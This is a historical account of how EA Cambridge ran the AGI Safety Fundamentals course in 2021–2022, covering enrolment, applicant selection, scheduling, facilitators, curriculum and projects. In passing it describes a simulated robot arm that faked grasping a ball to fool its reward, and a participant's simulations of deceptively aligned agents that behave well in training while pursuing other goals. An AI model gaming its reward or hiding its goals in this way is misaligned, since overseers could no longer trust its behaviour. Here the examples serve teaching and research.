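# How EA Cambridge ran AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2021–2022

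## From a Cambridge reading group to 520 participants

AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) was a free, part-time online course about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Participants worked through set readings, met weekly in groups of four to six with a facilitator who already knew the material, and could then spend a few weeks on a project of their own. Effective Altruism Cambridge (EA Cambridge) ran the course from January 2021 until its organisers left in 2022 to set up a separate organisation, BlueDot Impact. EA Cambridge is the Cambridge (UK) group of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

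Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. AGI safety researchers study what could go wrong with such systems and how to prevent it. Some work on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Others work on governance, the policies and institutions that would have to deal with the technology. AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) began as an alignment course and added governance when applicants asked for it.

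Dewi Erwan organised the course and Richard Ngo wrote its curriculum. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* grant report, Ngo had worked at the AI company DeepMind and was moving to a Cambridge PhD on the analogy between human intelligence and AGI, with up to $150,000 of support. Jamie Bernardi had studied physics at Cambridge and worked as a machine-learning engineer, according to the podcast episode *Getting started in AI safety & alignment w/ Jamie Bernardi*. He ran the reading group that grew into the course, later ran the course with Erwan, and co-founded BlueDot.

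### The reading group

In 2020 Cambridge had one regular activity for people interested in AI safety, a casual discussion group. Members read a paper or blog post and met to discuss it. Newcomers couldn't follow the conversation or tell whether they were expected to know machine learning, and they didn't return. Experienced members kept having to explain the same basic concepts. The regulars had large, random gaps in their knowledge, and attendance stayed low.

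Someone who gave up on the group had few other places to go. Bernardi remembers that the usual advice to beginners was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post technical work, or to talk to the researchers. But the forum was a long unsorted list, and beginners had no good way to tell a seminal post from a half-baked one. Researchers who talked to beginners spent hours repeating the basics, and this approach favoured people confident enough to ask an expert a naive question. Erwan compared the situation to a physicist urging people to contribute to quantum physics when no university teaches it.

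Erwan and Ngo discussed this in November 2020, and Ngo offered to write a structured curriculum. Bernardi recalls that it was originally meant as an onboarding course for the reading group. Ngo later explained that he had been thinking about what would have helped his past self the most. He borrowed the format from the discussion programmes that effective altruism groups already ran at universities. Because he had little time to write new material, he built the course mostly from other people's published papers, posts and lectures.

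### The three rounds

The pilot ran from January to March 2021. Erwan and Ngo recruited ten people who led local AI safety groups around the world. Ngo taught five of them for seven weeks. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose work on deceptive AI systems appears in the readings, taught the other five. The organisers chose these students both to test the curriculum and to have people who could facilitate later rounds.

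Ngo then revised the curriculum heavily, and applications for the second round opened in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50, but more than 250 people applied. The organisers accepted 168 of them, with 28 facilitators. The discussions ran through July and August, followed by the optional projects.

The course added governance in this summer round, in a fairly improvised way. Some applicants wanted it, so the organisers put together a short set of governance readings to replace the last three weeks for groups that preferred them. Only three of the 28 facilitators had a policy or governance focus. For the next round, organisers from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, worked with Ngo to design a full governance curriculum. *AI Governance Course* (2021), the launch post, argued that the field had no introduction that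 could serve many people and still offer depth, accountability and information about careers. The new track was to run for 11 weeks, with eight weeks of readings and group discussions, some speaker sessions and a four-week project, at two to four hours a week.

The January to March 2022 round had two complete tracks, alignment and governance, and was the last the team ran under EA Cambridge's name. BlueDot ran the next alignment round, for which *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* gives a deadline of 5 January 2023.

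One other AGISF curriculum appeared in October 2022. *Alignment 201 curriculum* (Ngo, 2022) was an advanced sequel for people who had finished the first course and knew deep learning and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good behaviour). It probably didn't run as a course that year. Ngo described it as mainly for independent reading until the team had tried a small pilot, and a commenter later asked when a discussion version might come. The same organisers also ran a course on alternative proteins, which had 400 participants in its second round.

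### How many people took part

The organisers published several sets of numbers over the years, and they don't agree. These are the most defensible figures.

| Round | Applicants | Participants | Facilitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, January–March 2021 | By recruitment of group leaders | 10 | 2 |
| Summer 2021 | 258 or 268 | 168 | 28 |
| January–March 2022, both tracks | About 650 (inferred) | 520 | No figure |
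| January–March 2022, alignment track only (inferred) | 450 | 342 offers | No figure |

Erwan gave the number of applications for summer 2021 as 268 when describing how the round came about, but as 258 when reporting the feedback. The unexplained difference could be due to duplicates, withdrawals or a typing error, and it has little effect on anything else.

The participant count matters more. Erwan's 168 is the most exact figure, and it comes from the fullest account of that round. Ngo wrote of around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, and Bernardi of 170 and 30; both look like rounded versions of the same thing. The odd one out is 230. In August 2022 Bernardi, writing as Jamie B (2022), in *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, described the course as having grown from 15 to 230 to 520 participants. But Erwan put everyone in the summer round, facilitators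 included, at roughly 200, so 230 participants can't be right. Bernardi himself later used the same number for the people who *applied*. Most likely an approximate count of applicants slipped into a series about participants. (The 15 for the pilot is also higher than the ten trainees, and still too high if Ngo and Hubinger are added in.)

That is reason to be a little wary of the 520 as well, since it comes from the same line of the advert and appears in no other source. It does have some indirect support from a set of figures that at first seems to contradict it.

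BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* (2024), a later follow-up on participants' careers, reports 450 applications and 342 offers for the same year. Its title and text refer only to the alignment course. If the 342 excludes the governance track, governance accounts for the remaining 178 or so of the 520. The application figures fit this reading. Jamie B's advert also mentioned 650 registrations of interest for the coming round, as many as the number of people who had applied to "round 2". That can't mean summer 2021, which drew fewer than 270 applications. If it means early 2022, about 200 people applied for governance on top of the 450 for alignment.

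All of this is inference, because no source gives a headcount for the governance track and some people who were offered places may not have taken part. Still, the two subtractions give similar results (about 200 governance applicants and 178 participants), which makes a total of 520 believable.

The rounds are also numbered in two ways. Bernardi, writing as Jamie B (2021), called the early 2022 round the third iteration in *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme*. BlueDot Impact's 2024 follow-up called it the second. The follow-up must mean the same round, because it compares people's later work with the career plans they had stated in January 2022. The later count presumably leaves out the ten-person pilot, which would also explain why "round 2" in the job advert seems to mean the 2022 round.

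### Why it grew

The course roughly tripled in size from one round to the next, if 168 and 520 are taken as the participant numbers. Bernardi explains this mainly by interest that already existed. People in effective altruism had promoted AI safety as a pressing problem for years, but had offered newly persuaded people little they could do about it. Bernardi calls this an "interest overhang". Most participants had already read a book or a few blog posts on the subject.

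The pandemic also helped, at least at first. Bernardi says the course went online partly by accident, because Covid interrupted plans for a larger course in Cambridge. Erwan thought lockdowns might explain some of the surprise in summer 2021, since many people were stuck at home and open to virtual programmes. That is a reasonable guess for that summer, but it explains less of the later demand. By August 2022, 650 people had registered interest in the next round, which the organisers had not yet promoted through their usual channels.

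An earlier project to build an online AI safety course for the same audience, RAISE, had failed, as its founder described in *RAISE post-mortem* (2019). More than 80 people volunteered to create the content, but most of them didn't show up consistently, so the founder gradually switched to paying people. For a long time RAISE could pay only about one full-time worker on a low wage, and it never had more than two months of funding ahead. After a year it moved to the EA Hotel, which let it expand to about four full-time workers and finish a first version quickly. Then an AI safety research organisation ended its experimental funding and the Long-Term Future Fund turned down a grant request. RAISE stopped in June 2019, after about two years of work.

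In November 2021 the founder of RAISE added a note comparing it with AGISF. The Cambridge team was using existing materials, while RAISE had tried to create its own, and this made the team's job "orders of magnitude easier". More money, time or senior people didn't seem to be the main difference. The founder was perplexed that nobody around RAISE had thought of using existing materials. Ngo, who had helped RAISE, was just as puzzled that the idea hadn't come up when he and the founder talked. He suggested that the deeper lesson was to start with a specific group of people who have a problem and make the smallest thing that solves it.

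This is clearly part of the explanation, since a team that doesn't have to write lectures can put its effort into groups, schedules and facilitators. But the two programs also differed in other ways. In a forum reply to Leong's *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?* (2019), a commenter named Habryka said the team seemed to have no experience of alignment research and lacked the technical background it was trying to teach. AGISF had Ngo and Hubinger, and it also had more readings to choose from. Roughly two thirds of the core readings in Ngo's late-2021 curriculum date from 2019 or after, so RAISE could not have assembled the same course in 2017 or 2018.

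### Two early objections

Some people in the field did not want the course to exist. Bernardi reports two early objections and takes both seriously.

Some people already working on AI safety thought the source materials were good enough. They had built their own understanding from the papers and suspected that anyone serious would do the same. Bernardi agrees that people willing to reason through the problem from scratch may well make good researchers, and that teaching large numbers made little sense when graduates of a course had few places to go next. But he argues that even very able people lose a lot of time building their own syllabus and may never find the most important ideas. He adds that a field eventually needs more people, and that a public curriculum gives outsiders something to criticise or add to.

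The argument about time seems the strongest of these, because it holds even if the critics are right about who makes a good researcher. The argument about numbers is weaker because it depends on the field needing more people, which some insiders doubted. One of them had told RAISE's founder that AI safety needed to grow in quality more than in quantity.

Other critics worried that by drawing attention to AGI, the course might inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thinks this was a fair concern when few people took near-term AGI seriously. But he replies that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, not just to learn what AGI could do. He adds that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, AGI was in the news so regularly that one course could draw very little extra attention to it.

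Neither reply settles the question for the rounds EA Cambridge ran. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, months after the last round, so it can't have been a reason for going ahead in 2021. Applicants also had an incentive to overstate their interest in a safety career in their applications, as Erwan pointed out in another context. Bernardi admits that his answers didn't satisfy everyone. The team judged that making the field easier to enter was worth the risk.

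### The grant and the move to BlueDot

By mid-2022 the organisers had more demand than they could handle. They still did much of the administration by hand and were short of facilitators. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, lists a grant of $2,009,000 to BlueDot Impact in June 2022. That was around ten times the cost of the 2022 alignment course, which BlueDot Impact later put at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for all 342 people with offers.

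The money was for general support, and Good Ventures lists it on the grant's page under Open Philanthropy's work on growing the effective altruism community. It didn't come from the AI risk budget, even though AGISF was the team's best-known course. That makes some sense, because the team was also teaching people about alternative proteins and planned to add other subjects.

BlueDot Impact gives its founding date as August 2022, two months after the award. The grant list probably shows a name that the team settled on later, since they were still weighing it that August and September because another project in biosecurity already used "BlueDot". The new organisation spun out of EA Cambridge with the people who had been mainly responsible for the earlier rounds, who said they left because they wanted to work only on the courses. BlueDot has since moved to London and now claims more than 10,000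 alumni on its website.

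## How applicants were selected and sorted into groups

For the pilot, Erwan and Ngo had approached the leaders of local AI safety groups directly. In summer 2021 anyone could apply, so for the first time the organisers had to choose among applicants. They advertised the application form on AI safety mailing lists and on the mailing list and Slack workspace (a shared chat space) for effective altruism groups, among other places. They also had funding to send every applicant a free book about AI safety.

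### The application form

The summer form relied on open-ended questions, such as what the applicant would like to learn about AI safety. Some people answered at length and others wrote one sentence, which made it slow and hard to work out what each person already knew. Erwan later listed the form among the round's mistakes, because the vague questions had led to inconsistent decisions and the organisers had probably turned away some good candidates for giving short answers.

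Admission depended on whether an applicant fitted the target audience and whether there were enough facilitators. Ngo thought the course would be most useful to people with a technical background, such as mathematics or computer science, though newcomers to machine learning could follow it. The organisers accepted 168 of 258 applicants, or 65%. Erwan didn't say how many of the other 90 were turned down as unsuitable and how many for lack of facilitators. At five to a group, admitting all 90 would have taken 18 groups on top of the 33 that ran. Those 33 were led by 28 facilitators, five of whom took two groups each.

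The next form had drop-down options and more explicit questions about experience. According to BlueDot Impact, applicants to the 2022 alignment track gave a CV or LinkedIn profile, their experience in AI safety and their career plans. A CV makes assessors less dependent on how much an applicant chooses to write. The organisers made offers to 342 of the 450 applicants (76%).

That higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the organisers lowered their standards. The course now had separate tracks with a stated audience for each, which may have discouraged some poorly suited people from applying. Facilitators were still scarce, and the organisers messaged people they knew at the last minute to ask for help. For the following round, they wrote in *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* that they were most excited about people who could go on to technical alignment research, such as software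 engineers and students of technical subjects. They still expected 25–50% of participants to come from other backgrounds.

Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that even with better questions, many applicants to a later BlueDot round had second-guessed what the organisers were looking for. Some also felt restricted by a guideline of four sentences per answer, which BlueDot then raised to seven.

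### From a ranking to a group

The organisers wanted everyone in a group to have a similar level of knowledge, which had never been the case in the old Cambridge reading group. They ranked participants and facilitators using their own rough estimates of each person's prior AI safety knowledge, machine-learning skill and career level. For machine learning, Erwan sorted the facilitators into computer science undergraduates, people with skills but no PhD, people with a PhD, and professionals. He later said that these categories weren't robust.

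The organisers then divided the participants into batches of 15 with similar rankings, and added three similarly ranked facilitators to each. Everyone in a batch filled in the same poll on LettuceMeet, a website where people mark the hours they are free. Thomas Woodside wrote an algorithm that collected the answers and looked for three meeting times, each suiting one facilitator and a different five participants. The totals fit this method well, since 11 batches would give exactly 33 groups and 165 places, three fewer than the number of people admitted.

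Suppose the three facilitators in one batch are free on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday respectively. Of the 15 participants, four can only do Tuesday, three can only do Thursday and four can only do Saturday. Two more can do either Tuesday or Thursday, and the last two can do either Thursday or Saturday. Every group gets five people if one person from each flexible pair joins the Thursday group and the other two go to Tuesday and Saturday. An organiser who filled Thursday first, because seven people are free then and it looks easiest to fill, might use both people who could also have done Tuesday. That would leave four people for Tuesday and six for Saturday.

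This can be done by hand when there are only three possible times, but a real poll covered every hour of the week, and there are 756,756 ways to divide 15 people among three facilitators in groups of five.

Erwan mentions two simpler methods. One is a single poll for everyone, which would have been very messy. The other is to form the groups first and let them find their own times, which probably wouldn't have worked across so many time zones.

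The organisers sorted people into batches by background before they knew when anyone was free, which also made scheduling harder. A participant in Australia could easily be the only person in a batch who was awake at a given hour. Erwan reported that rescheduling caused significant friction in some groups, especially those that spanned very different time zones. Facilitators still generally thought that matching people by expertise was important.

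### Where the poll broke

The algorithm needed accurate information about when people were free, and LettuceMeet often failed to provide it. For participants in India, the grid showed one hour of the day instead of 24. Erwan sent them a poll on another site, When2meet, and copied their answers across by hand.

The grid's day headings were confusing in other time zones. Erwan had set the grid to start at midnight on Monday, British Summer Time, which is 4 p.m. on Sunday in California. A Californian therefore saw a column headed Sunday that ran from 4 p.m. on Sunday to 4 p.m. on Monday. To offer 10 a.m. on Monday, that person had to mark 10 a.m. under Sunday, because marking it under Monday would have offered Tuesday.

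The grid also showed the dates of the first week, so many people thought they were giving their availability for that week only. Erwan needed to know which hours they could keep free every week. Erwan tried to explain this and blamed the remaining confusion on poor communication.

BlueDot later replaced LettuceMeet with its own availability tool, but Jones found that some people still offered a single free hour for a two-hour session.

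### The 2022 system and the hours it took

By August 2022, when Bernardi advertised for an engineer to take over the software, the team had replaced most of these arrangements. It kept its records in Airtable, an online database, and used automations to connect Airtable to Slack and Google Calendar. A Python script used numerical scores to cluster participants with similar backgrounds. A web app collected people's availability, and another algorithm then divided about 50 people at a time into groups of about six participants and one facilitator.

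The steps followed much the same order as in 2021, but each batch was nearly three times as large. That should have made scheduling easier, because a larger batch is more likely to contain several people in the same awkward time zone.

Even so, the course took a lot of staff time. BlueDot Impact reports that two people spent two weeks assessing applications for the 2022 alignment track. If they worked 40-hour weeks and did nothing else, they spent an average of about 21 minutes on each of the 450 applications. One person then worked full-time on logistics for three months, which left little time for events or for helping the most engaged participants.

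Grouping people was one of the largest jobs. Bernardi's advert estimated that it took 80 hours a week for the first two or three weeks of a round, the equivalent of two full-time staff. For a round of 500, that comes to between 19 and 29 minutes per participant, which is a lot for a process that was already partly automated. One reason may be that the clustering script wasn't connected to the database.

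The other job was finding a different session for people who couldn't make their usual time, which took five to ten hours a week for 500 participants. In summer 2021 these people had to message Erwan, miss the week or ask their whole group to move. Bernardi wanted the new engineer to build a tool that would let participants choose another session themselves. He described the infrastructure as a major reason the team couldn't run the course more often.

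Later rounds suggest that much of this work was avoidable. BlueDot Impact wrote in 2024 that logistics by then took about a fifth of one person's time. Even with software, staff had to handle by hand 15% of the 1,052 requests to switch groups that Jones counted in the March 2024 alignment round, sometimes because of software faults and sometimes because the person had so few free hours that no good alternative existed. BlueDot had also begun to score applications with AI, but people still made the decisions, and reading more than a thousand applications took several days.

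### Many participants or the most promising

After the summer round, Erwan was unsure whether the course should admit as many people as possible or concentrate on those who seemed most likely to contribute to AI safety research. He thought there might be benefits in having 1,000 or more people a year understand the arguments better, though they might need a separate programme that weighed the case for and against AI safety being important. He also asked whether organisers could accurately identify the most promising applicants.

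Woodside, who wrote the scheduling algorithm, had already helped to test this on a similar discussion programme at Yale. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* (McCurdy and Woodside, 2021) compared interview scores with how involved people later became in Yale's effective altruism group. Interviewers had scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The organisers later ranked the people they had admitted by involvement, from those who dropped out to those who became president of the group. They measured how well the scores matched this ranking with Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two orderings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The results for four rounds were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, none of them statistically significant. Yale's group had been one of the few to recommend selective admission, but it now advised groups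 with enough capacity not to be selective.

Several commenters objected that the analysis covered only admitted applicants. Among professional basketball players, for example, height doesn't predict pay very well, but that doesn't mean teams should ignore it. The Yale organisers replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the spring rounds, which should have reduced this problem. The samples were also tiny, with at most 17 people in each ranking. For spring 2020, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.67 to 0.66, which is consistent with a strong relationship in either direction. So the study gives good reason to doubt that those interviews were worth the effort, but not much reason to think that selection can never work. Organisers at the London School of Economics later analysed their own scores and found that they predicted overall performance, though not extremely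 well.

The best evidence from the course itself is *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024), which compared applicants whom assessors had marked "strong yes" with the other people they admitted to the March 2024 round.

| Outcome | "Strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator singled them out as promising | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
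| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in facilitators' recommendations was statistically significant. Jones suggests that the strongest applicants were often keener but busier, and that some saw no need for a project because they already did similar work in their jobs.

Jones also found that people rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its strong participants, and took this as a sign that the ratings had some predictive power. But a "strong yes" rating was itself one way to count as a strong participant, which weakens this evidence. More usefully, Jones looked up some of the rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them. The assessors in 2024 had calibrated scores and clearer questions, so the organisers in summer 2021, who had a vague form, probably did no better.

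The organisers may not have had much choice about how selective to be. Jones notes that BlueDot had debated whether to make room for every good applicant or to admit only good ones, but that the number of facilitators had usually limited the places anyway. When places are short, organisers have to be selective, because each person they admit takes a place from someone else. Recruiting facilitators was therefore probably a better remedy for mistaken rejections than refining the scores, since each extra facilitator made room for about five more people, however poor the scoring was.

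### Local or global groups

Erwan was also undecided whether groups should meet locally. People who meet in person probably understand each other better, and they may form a lasting community. But most cities don't have enough interested applicants and good facilitators. Even if a city could fill a group, its members would probably differ more in their knowledge of AI safety and machine learning than members chosen from anywhere. The organisers would then lose some of the benefit of ranking people.

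For the early 2022 round, EA Cambridge kept online groups as the default but asked applicants about meeting in person, and hoped to form local groups where it could. It also offered its guides and other materials to anyone who wanted to run the course in their own area.

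## Weekly discussions, facilitators and final projects

In summer 2021 every group met online. The round opened in mid-July with an optional talk by Ngo introducing machine learning to people who knew little about it. Each week for the next seven weeks, participants did about two hours of reading, then discussed it with their group and facilitator in a 90-minute Zoom call. They could then spend four weeks on an optional project.

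The organisers also held five talks by AI safety researchers and two online socials. Participants could join a channel on the course's Slack where an app called Donut paired people at random each week for a one-to-one conversation.

People who answered the final survey spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, over an hour more than the reading and meeting add up to. Some spent far longer, including one participant who counted 85 hours in total for doing every core reading and 90% of the optional ones, and writing a summary of each text.

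### The curriculum

These were the topics of the alignment track as Ngo had revised it for the January 2022 round:

- **Week 0 (optional):** an introduction to machine learning
- **Week 1:** what AGI would be, and when it might arrive
- **Week 2:** how an AI system could end up with goals its developers didn't intend
- **Week 3:** how such systems might cause a catastrophe, and types of solution
- **Week 4:** training AI on human behaviour and feedback
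- **Week 5:** breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check
- **Week 6:** interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) and mathematical theories of AI agents
- **Week 7:** AI governance
- **Week 8 (four weeks later):** project presentations

Many participants in the summer round finished the course still confused about the difference between outer and inner alignment, which is part of week 2. Outer alignment means rewarding an AI system for what you actually want. In a standard example of failure, a simulated robot arm was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. Inner alignment is about what the system learns to pursue, which can differ from what its developers rewarded. In the usual analogy, evolution favoured people who had many children, but people ended up wanting many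 other things, and some choose to have no children.

A few participants found the readings too philosophical and wanted more about current machine learning. By late 2022 Ngo had added a short reading on how existing systems behave, replaced a theoretical introduction to inner alignment with a paper that reports experiments, and given interpretability its own week. He didn't say he made these changes because of the complaints, but they fit the complaints well.

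A pilot participant pointed out that the new core readings for week 2 assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals. Before the course, this person had thought that any AI trained on an objective must pursue goals in the world, and only one of the pilot's readings had shown that this wasn't logically necessary. Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question and swapped in a reading that covers it.

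The governance track was for people considering careers in policy. The alignment track spent one week on governance, covering broad strategy and building the field, and Ngo referred anyone who wanted to evaluate particular policies to the governance track. That track's original weekly outline is no longer public, because it was removed from the post *AI Governance Course* once it was out of date. Week 7 included a guide to organisations where participants might apply for work. The version by BlueDot Impact (2023) covered machine learning, catastrophic risks and the difficulty of making AI safe before standards and regulation, so by then governance participants also studied a fair amount of the alignment material.

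### What participants liked and didn't like

In the final survey for summer 2021, participants were asked to rate each part of the course out of 10, and 83 of the 168 responded. The standard deviation of the ratings shows how much they disagreed.

| Element | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | 8.41 | 1.59 |
| Discussions | 7.80 | 2.06 |
| Speaker events | 7.76 | 1.32 |
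| Readings | 7.48 | 1.71 |
| Final project | 6.55 | 2.52 |
| Exercises | 5.74 | 1.98 |

Many participants said the weekly meeting was valuable because it made them do the reading. One had been planning to read some of the texts for several years. Participants also liked having an overview in a sensible order, chosen by someone who knew the field. One person said they would otherwise have "ambled around the internet" without reading anything of substance.

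Participants said it was easier to take the risks seriously because their groups treated them as a real concern and not as science fiction. About 83% of respondents felt comfortable contributing to the discussions, and another 11% "kind of" did. Those who didn't said they knew less than the others, were more junior, had no strong opinions or struggled with the language.

One person who took the governance track attributed more than 95% of its value to the reading, and encouraged others to work through the curriculum alone. People who valued accountability also got a lot out of the reading, but might not have done it without a meeting to prepare for. The published curriculum therefore seems to have been quite useful by itself to someone with enough discipline.

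The exercises were mostly longer questions to think about during or after the reading. One from the 2022 curriculum asked participants to work out which human mental skills evolved for ancestral environments and are still useful today. Facilitators generally didn't ask about the exercises, so participants saw little reason to do them, though a minority found them very helpful. Participants may also have lacked time. Ngo gave reading times for every core text in six of the seven discussion weeks of the January 2022 curriculum, and these total 80 to 125 minutes a week. If the summer's readings were about as long, participants had little of the two hours left for an exercise in most weeks.

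An average of about 30 people came to each talk. Participants who missed talks mostly said that the time didn't suit their time zone or that the organisers had announced the event too late. They could watch a recording instead. One participant said the talks made it clear how few women worked in AI safety, and Erwan took this as a reason to invite more female researchers.

The two socials drew about ten people each. Those who came found them very valuable, and Erwan thought there should have been more, since they were easy to organise and many participants had said that making connections was a major benefit of the course. The random pairings were limited by Donut's free plan, which covered only 24 people. Erwan thought $479 a month for a plan that covered 199 was ridiculously expensive, but two months would have cost less than $6 per participant, which seems reasonable for something participants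 said they wanted more of.

The first mistake Erwan listed was not building a proper team. Erwan had delegated many tasks, but nobody else was responsible for the socials, the talks or rescheduling. Erwan thought a team would have prevented many of the other problems.

### Who led the groups

Most facilitators weren't established researchers. The organisers classed 11 of the 28 in summer 2021 as computer science undergraduates, 13 as having machine-learning skills but no PhD, three as having a PhD in machine learning and one as a machine-learning professional. All of them had read about AI safety before, to varying degrees. The 15 who answered the facilitators' survey had already read an average of 68% of the core readings and 38% of the optional ones, so they may have read some of the core material only days before their groups did.

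Participants still gave their facilitators the highest rating in the table. Facilitators mainly guided a conversation, and someone who had read a bit more than the group could apparently do that well. But people whose groups broke up were probably less likely to fill in the survey, so the average rating may be too high.

The organisers offered facilitators a one-hour workshop to discuss good practice and role-play a difficult discussion. They also wrote a guide with general tips and prompts for each week. One prompt in the 2022 curriculum asked what participants would do with an AI that could match a top scientist's research but work 10 or 100 times faster. BlueDot Impact later described the 2022 discussion plans as just a few open-ended prompts, which left much to the facilitator. For the early 2023 round, outside trainers helped BlueDot replace the one-hour workshop with two 90-minute sessions.

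Facilitators spent an average of 2.6 hours a week on the course outside the sessions. When Erwan asked what had worked for them, they described several ways of giving participants more control:

- Some spent the first ten minutes having everyone read the prompts, write their own and vote for the ones they wanted to discuss.
- Others kept a shared document where people could add questions and comments.
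- Some asked each participant to choose a week, summarise its readings and chair the discussion.

They advised future facilitators to let people socialise at the start, ask what each person wanted from the session and bring the group back when it went off on a tangent. One participant wanted facilitators to push people to form explicit opinions and explain them from first principles, so that the group could separate what people knew from what they believed.

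The best session length varied. Some people wanted to talk for hours, while others were tired or had run out of things to say after an hour. For the next round, Erwan kept 90 minutes as the default but planned to let groups stop after 60 and to encourage a break halfway through.

### Pay, and the shortage of facilitators

The facilitators in summer 2021 were probably volunteers, although none of the organisers' accounts say so. The facilitators who described what they had gained mentioned enjoyment, learning and helping the field, but not money. The organisers presented pay as part of the January 2022 round, and Ngo added pay to his announcement only in December 2021, seven weeks after publishing it. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, whose author took the course in 2021, mentions offers of paid facilitator roles only for 2022 and 2023.

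For January 2022 the organisers offered facilitators £800 (about $1,000) each, so that people with the right knowledge could take part whatever their finances. Facilitators could also donate the money. Ngo estimated the work at two to three hours a week for eight weeks, but Bernardi advertised it as about four. Bernardi's figure is much closer to what the summer's facilitators had reported, once the session itself is included. At four hours a week, the pay comes to £25 an hour. Applicants needed to be familiar with at least half of the readings or concepts in one of the two curricula, but didn't need experience of leading discussions.

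Even with pay, there weren't enough facilitators, and BlueDot Impact called the shortage a significant barrier to growth. At five or six participants per group, a round of 520 would have needed roughly 87 to 104 groups, compared with 33 in summer 2021. If all the summer's facilitators had returned and led as many groups as before, the course would still have been 54 to 71 groups short. To fill the gap with its own graduates, it would have had to recruit about a third or more of the summer's participants within a few months.

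Some graduates became facilitators, as had been planned since the pilot, but the course was growing faster than it could produce them. BlueDot later recruited Teaching Fellows, who work half-time to full-time and each facilitate five to ten courses. It tests candidates in a mock discussion and gives those it selects specialised training. A Teaching Fellow gets much more practice than someone who leads one group for eight weeks, and the organisers need to recruit far fewer people.

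### Groups that dwindled

Erwan reported that a few groups "seemed to whittle away to nothing" in summer 2021 while others thrived. Small groups are fragile. If two people drop out of a group of five and a third is away one week, only two are left to talk to the facilitator, which gives the remaining members less reason to come.

Erwan thought that poor matching, weak facilitation and difficulty with rescheduling had all played a part. The organisers had emailed participants a drop-out form after the first week, but they didn't follow up consistently when someone missed more than one session. For the next round, Erwan proposed several remedies:

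- The organisers would vet and train facilitators better, and have backup facilitators ready in case someone became less available.
- Participants who couldn't make one week's session would be able to join another group for that week.
- If a group's attendance became very low, its remaining members could move to another group.
- An opening event would let people meet participants from other groups and make the course feel more real.

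Erwan also considered reshuffling all the groups halfway through, which might have doubled the number of people each participant got to know. But every group would have had to rebuild trust, and scheduling could have been very difficult, so Erwan was leaning towards keeping groups together.

Across the whole summer 2021 round, about 120 of the 168 participants (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions, though this figure may not be very accurate. BlueDot Impact says that in 2022 the organisers had no idea who was doing the readings or attending each session, because facilitators mostly ignored the attendance form. Erwan's plans for the summer 2021 round included automatic reminders to facilitators who didn't fill it in, so the 2021 records were probably incomplete too. BlueDot now records attendance when people log in to a session, and breaks up groups that too few people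 attend.

### The final projects

After the seven weeks of discussions, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on a capstone project they chose themselves. The organisers weren't sure what this part should look like and didn't explain it properly until around week 6. A talk on theory of change (how a piece of research is supposed to lead to a useful result) came towards the end of the four weeks, too late for most people to use it in choosing a project.

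Ngo's later guidance suggested three kinds of project. Participants could build technical skills, for example by training a neural network or reproducing a published experiment. They could summarise or criticise existing work. Or they could try something new, such as looking for cases where a language model is able to do what the user wants but doesn't. He gave the example of a model that writes code. If the user's code contains a subtle bug, the model may add more bugs to match the code's style. Ngo expected projects to take at least ten hours. He acknowledged that many of his suggestions would take longer, and he was happy for people to present unfinished work.

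Participants rated the projects 6.55 on average, and these ratings varied more than those for any other part of the course. Erwan explained that most of the negative ratings came from people who hadn't completed a project, so the average probably understates the projects' value to those who did. People who finished one valued having a reason to do their own research and a deadline for it. Some would have done the same work anyway but said the course had improved it.

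Many people wanted more time, someone to work with, or more support from their group, their facilitator or an expert. One suggested handing in drafts for discussion after a few weeks and finishing the project later. Another said a 15-minute chat about whether an idea was the right size would have helped immensely. Both seem like easy ways to keep people from giving up, though the chat would have been useful mostly at the beginning.

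The organisers didn't publish how many people finished a project in either summer 2021 or 2022. Erwan shared some of the summer's projects with their authors' consent, and a few people have written about theirs elsewhere.

The best-known project probably came from the pilot. Neel Nanda, who was in Hubinger's group, had found the alignment field confusing when he tried to enter it, so he began an overview of what its researchers do and why. It sorts their work into five broad approaches, including work on specific ways AI could cause a catastrophe and proposals for building safe AGI. By the time he published a 4,000-word summary in late 2021, the full draft was 25,000 words, more than 30 people had given him feedback, and he had spent about 70 hours on it, seven times what the course suggested for a project.

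A participant in the 2022 round built small simulations to investigate deceptively aligned agents, which behave well in training while pursuing some other goal. According to *AI Safety Activities*, the participant put the code and results online with ideas for extending the work. They also joined that year's AI Safety Camp, where people do research in teams, and worked on penalising agents that betray each other. That project led to a paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

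For 2022, Erwan planned to explain the projects from the start, let people work in teams and hold more check-ins. Established organisations might mentor some projects, and the most promising might get funding to continue. Erwan felt that the summer round had "kind of ebbed away" without a definite end, and hoped to finish the next one with a project showcase and a careers fair.

### Reading in the meeting at Harvard and MIT

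In autumn 2022, two student groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, had participants do all the core reading during meetings to make sure it got done. Both groups used an adapted version of Ngo's alignment curriculum. The Harvard group had run the course with take-home readings that spring.

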